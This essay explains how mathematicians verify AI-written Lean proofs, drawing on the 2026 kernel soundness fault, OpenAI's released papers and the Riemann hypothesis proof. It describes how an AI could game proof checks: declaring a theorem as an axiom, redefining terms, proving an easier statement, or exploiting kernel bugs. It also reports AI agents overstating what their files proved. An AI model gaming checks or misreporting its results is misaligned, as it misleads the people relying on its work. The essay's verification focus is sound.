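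Lean uses a different system of logic, but a computer can check each step in the same mechanical way. To prove that 3 is odd, for example, an author has to supply a whole number k such that 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts k = 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and rejects k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. For harder theorems, a person or an AI writes higher-level commands, and Lean expands them into a complete proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step of that proof. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) calls the part of Lean that expands the commands "untrusted by design", because the kernel should reject any mistakes that part makes.

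Authors usually build on Mathlib, a shared library. It holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it or why, and few checks in any field are so completely independent of the maker. The kernel would accept a proof by Goldman's Nelson, who believes a mathematical truth for confused reasons, if every step happened to be valid, and it would reject a famous mathematician's proof if it had a gap.

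The maker does affect how much checking a proof needs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is a sensible precaution against reward hacking. The manual describes four checks of increasing strength:

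| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Catches unfinished steps in this theorem |
| List of axioms | Catches unfinished steps in earlier results, and extra assumptions |
| Fresh check of the compiled files | Catches code that slips a theorem past the kernel |
| Comparator, with several kernels | Catches altered statements, hostile code, and faults that only some kernels have |

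### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out what a recipient should ask about a Lean proof in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

He illustrates the first question with a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

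```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers. Excluding only the case where a, b and c are all zero wouldn't fix the statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Lean accepts the line as a well-formed statement, but no valid proof of it exists, so someone would soon notice this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers to require positive numbers but accidentally also requires n to be a multiple of 4. Fermat himself proved that case in the 17th century, but nobody proved the full theorem until the 1990s. An AI could prove the easy version, and Lean would accept the proof. A recipient who checked only whether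 Lean accepted it would think the AI had proved the whole theorem.

A competent person can read one line quickly, but some statements depend on many definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

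That argument is reasonable for this theorem, although it sounds circular. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. The argument fails if a definition is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete. Somebody still has to read the definitions, but can concentrate on finding any that are too broad.

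Another safeguard is for two people to write the statement separately. A commenter on *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a post about an AI-written proof, had formalised the same conjecture by hand before the post appeared. With a little extra code, the AI's proof also proved the commenter's version. Two people working separately are much less likely to both make the same mistake in the statement than one person is to make it.

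### Compiling, assumptions and altered definitions

Compiling a proof is simple in principle but may need a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. It compiled after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because Lean code can do anything when it runs, including deleting files.

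Code that compiles may still assume what it should prove. An agent could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then prove it in one line by citing the axiom. Lean would accept this, because the theorem does follow from the axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for steps to be proved later. The command `#print axioms` reveals both by listing everything a proof assumes. The manual treats only three axioms as standard: one makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty collection, and one concerns grouping equivalent objects.

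An author can also change what the words in a statement mean. The comparator program guards against this by checking the work against a challenge file that the recipient wrote or trusts. The slides of *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Lean's creator, give a small example in which the challenge requires a number called `large` and a proof that 37 is less than it. Comparator accepts a solution that supplies 38, but it would reject one that supplied 12 and redefined "less than" to make the proof work, because the statement and every definition behind it must match the challenge exactly.

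In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, the language model instances that write a small website apply Buzzard's questions to their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files proved. AI agents found these overstatements by reading, so the count is less certain than the kernels' results. Even so, no kernel could have caught them, because a kernel doesn't check whether the prose matches the proof. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they let a model write its own specifications for code.

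### The soundness fault of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, turned out to be unsound, meaning that it could accept a proof of a false statement. The case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually becomes 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 becomes 3, then 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

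On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick behind it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that can never be true. In Lean's logic any statement follows from `False`, so the same trick could make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after his report, and de Moura published an account on 1 August.

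The fault was in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. The kernel processes such a definition by building an auxiliary version of it. Some parameters were missing from that version, so the kernel never checked their contents, and an author could hide an invalid expression in them.

Proofs written in the usual way could not trigger the fault, because Lean's front end checks those parameters before passing them to the kernel. Someone had to write code that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The fault was also in the program, not in Lean's logic. It therefore gives little reason to doubt proofs written in the usual way, and anyone can recheck an old proof with the repaired kernel. It matters more for AI-written proofs that nobody has read, since they could contain code that bypasses the front end.

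Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. De Moura explains that nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed in a newer version. He concludes that checking with a second kernel still works, since the file needed two different bugs to pass both, but only if people keep both kernels up to date.

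Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had let through. He compared the arrangement to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson's objection, but the researcher was looking for faults, so it is not an example of a second kernel catching an invalid proof that someone had offered as valid.

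Two kernels with rare, unrelated faults will almost never fail on the same proof by chance, but this doesn't hold when someone searches for a proof that both will wrongly accept. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that his file exploited both faults, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the public report about nanoda. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

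Breitner responded to the fault with a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Nobody has to trust Claude, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Relying on con-leche still requires trusting that official kernel, the consistency of set theory, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against a bad compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would now go unnoticed only if it occurred in both languages.

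### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, which had worked for an average of three hours on each result. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, over a sign error. Buzzard says 290 of the results had Lean code, but he also gives the share as around 45%, which would be about 325.

The three withdrawals are too few to count as evidence for Lean. Even if the papers had failed independently, chance alone would put all three among the papers without code about one time in five. If the papers shared a single error, the withdrawals are hardly evidence at all. The case for the papers with Lean code depends on how Lean works and on whether somebody has asked the four questions about each one. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had done that systematically, and he had no reason to expect failures.

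In about 38 of the 290 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a smaller result that Buzzard still considers impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did. That reader would then be relying on an unchecked written argument for the main result.

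Even when the code proves the main theorem, it may not support the written proof. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. An AI had translated the argument into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They point out that an AI that has to produce something Lean accepts can depart from the text, for instance by proving a step in another way.

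This matters to someone who wants to learn from the paper or build on its method. If the formal statement is right, though, it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof establishes it by a separate route. Readers of AI-written papers are in a similar position to readers of a chain of thought, because the text appears to give the reason for a result that was actually reached another way.

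A faithful translation must resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that this is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop and which no computer can solve for every program. So no program can always translate correctly, but people can still compare one particular statement with its translation, which is all that Buzzard's first question requires.

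### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had tried since 1859 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no written version. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

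The next day the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), going through Buzzard's questions in turn. Matching the statement to the claim was easy here, because Mathlib already contained the hypothesis and experts had examined it. In words, Mathlib's version is:

*For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

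The Lean code writes the excluded even numbers as −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. Since n can be 0, the list correctly starts at −2. Whoever wrote this had considered that 0 counts as a natural number, the detail that spoils Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem. The statement also excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

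Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one stated in Mathlib. Several kernels accepted the proof, including some that outside programmers wrote in other languages. The kernels checked an exported file that contained no executable code, so nothing in the original files could interfere with them.

The certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. The same code proves a more general version for a family of related functions, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all five of its main theorems. Every file compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

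Andrew Sutherland of MIT made similar checks and documented them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. Nanoda took 28 minutes on a large computer, and con-leche took just over three minutes. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean had given no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A hurried reader of the results could mistake this for a rejection.

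Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's agent helped check a proof that Anthropic's model had helped find. The agent's report that everything was fine would have been weak evidence on its own, because agents' reports are often wrong. But the kernels produce their own results, Sutherland published logs and hashes, Rubinstein published his scripts, and other people repeated the work. For the Riemann proof, then, process evidence about how people had run the checks mattered, but how Claude found the argument had no bearing on whether the theorem was true.

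On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that comparator confirmed the same five statements and that six kernels accepted the proof after five hours. He ran comparator without the sandbox because his computers didn't allow it. Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result.

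A second proof of the hypothesis became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement. According to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Those reports don't settle whether Masullo can repair the argument. Because the proof has no formal version, experts will have to read it to find out, which could take far longer than the single day it took to check the 17 million lines.

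### Two objections from 1979

Long before language models existed, mathematicians and philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody can read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. A computer had to check well over a thousand cases, too many for a person to go through.

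In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning a mathematician could go through one from beginning to end. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. When Simon's proofs grow too long to write down, he assures the others that he has checked a result, and they accept it because "Simon says so". Tymoczko thought "the computer says so" was an argument of the same form. If people are right to trust the computer and not Simon, it must be because they have better evidence that the computer is reliable, and that evidence comes from experience of the world, not from mathematics.

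He was right about where the trust comes from, but Lean has made the evidence much better than it was in 1979. The Martians had only Simon and no way to test him, whereas someone who receives the Riemann proof can check it with six kernels written by different people, read the code of the smallest, and examine a formal proof that one of the six is sound.

The same year, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct. They argued that a mathematical proof becomes credible through a social process in which colleagues read it, retell it, simplify it and use it in their own work, finding errors along the way. They expected formal proofs about programs to be too long and dull for anyone to read, so these proofs would never go through that process.

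Nobody has read the 17 million lines, as they predicted. Cutts (2026) calculates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading them would take 1.7 million minutes, or over 13 years of full-time work, at 100 characters a line and 1,000 characters a minute. But people did scrutinise the parts that the result depends on. Experts examined Mathlib's statement, programmers attacked and repaired the kernels, and dozens of people compiled the code within a day. The social process now concerns a short statement and a few checkers. People can read both, and can reuse the checkers for every later proof.

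### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

How someone judges these cases depends on what they want from a proof. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and the formal version of that proof took some 20 years of human labour. He thinks the important thing about mathematics is its consistency and unequalled reliability, on which science depends. By that standard, a valid Lean proof is as good as a proof can be, whether or not anyone enjoys reading it.

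In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians come to understand a claim by doubting it. Someone told that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a line that meets it in three and, by failing, come to see why the claim is true. Lean rejects any step that the proof doesn't justify, but the reader of a certificate hasn't done any doubting and so hasn't gained that insight.

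People who accept a computer-checked proof rely on "authority" to different degrees. Someone who has only heard that the Lean community certified the proof is relying on experts, as Hardwig's layperson does, while someone who runs the kernels at home relies on an instrument and could find out if the experts were wrong. Neither person learns from this why the primes behave as they do.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Friedman. They hold that people must be able to understand a proof's ideas and pass them on. They think a proof differs from other evidence because a person can in principle check it without taking anyone's word. They grant that proofs written by people often have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and that formal proofs are widely considered the ideal of certainty. But they suggest that the flood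 of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to decide they want more than certainty. Cutts quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who had declared a year earlier that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof.

This is a strong argument about what mathematics is for, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. De Toffoli and Duede concede that proofs people can understand more often contain mistakes. The Riemann hypothesis would be just as true, and the evidence for it just as strong, if we called the 17 million lines something other than a proof.

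### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Many papers in number theory prove results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". Number theorists can now drop the "if" without understanding Alpöge's argument, because they need only its conclusion. A mathematician who hopes to use the method on another problem gains very little from the certificate, because checking a proof with a kernel doesn't show which ideas make it work.

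People began to work these out within a day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 parts. The argument uses number theory to put an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. It then uses analysis to conclude from this bound that the zeta function has no zeros to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2. A symmetry of the function rules out zeros to the left as well. Most of the difficulty is in the first part.

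Rubinstein has written a much longer guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. A reader who had only the guide would therefore have to regard the theorem as unproved. The Lean code proves it completely, but hardly anyone can follow the code.

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, thinks that writing a proof by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because the author has to find the best way to state and prove it. When he only wants to check quickly that a result is correct, he lets an AI write the Lean code. He also uses such checks as safe points in papers of over 100 pages, where one mistaken estimate can ruin everything after it, and finds that they let him take more risks.

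Readable explanations of AI proofs bring back the problem that Bastounis and colleagues raised. A guide written with an AI's help may describe a plausible argument that differs from the one Lean checked, and the kernels check only the code. Rubinstein deals with this by listing which inputs he takes from the Lean code and what he has yet to write up. The map of the argument links each step to the lines of code behind it, so a reader who doubts the explanation can check it against the code.
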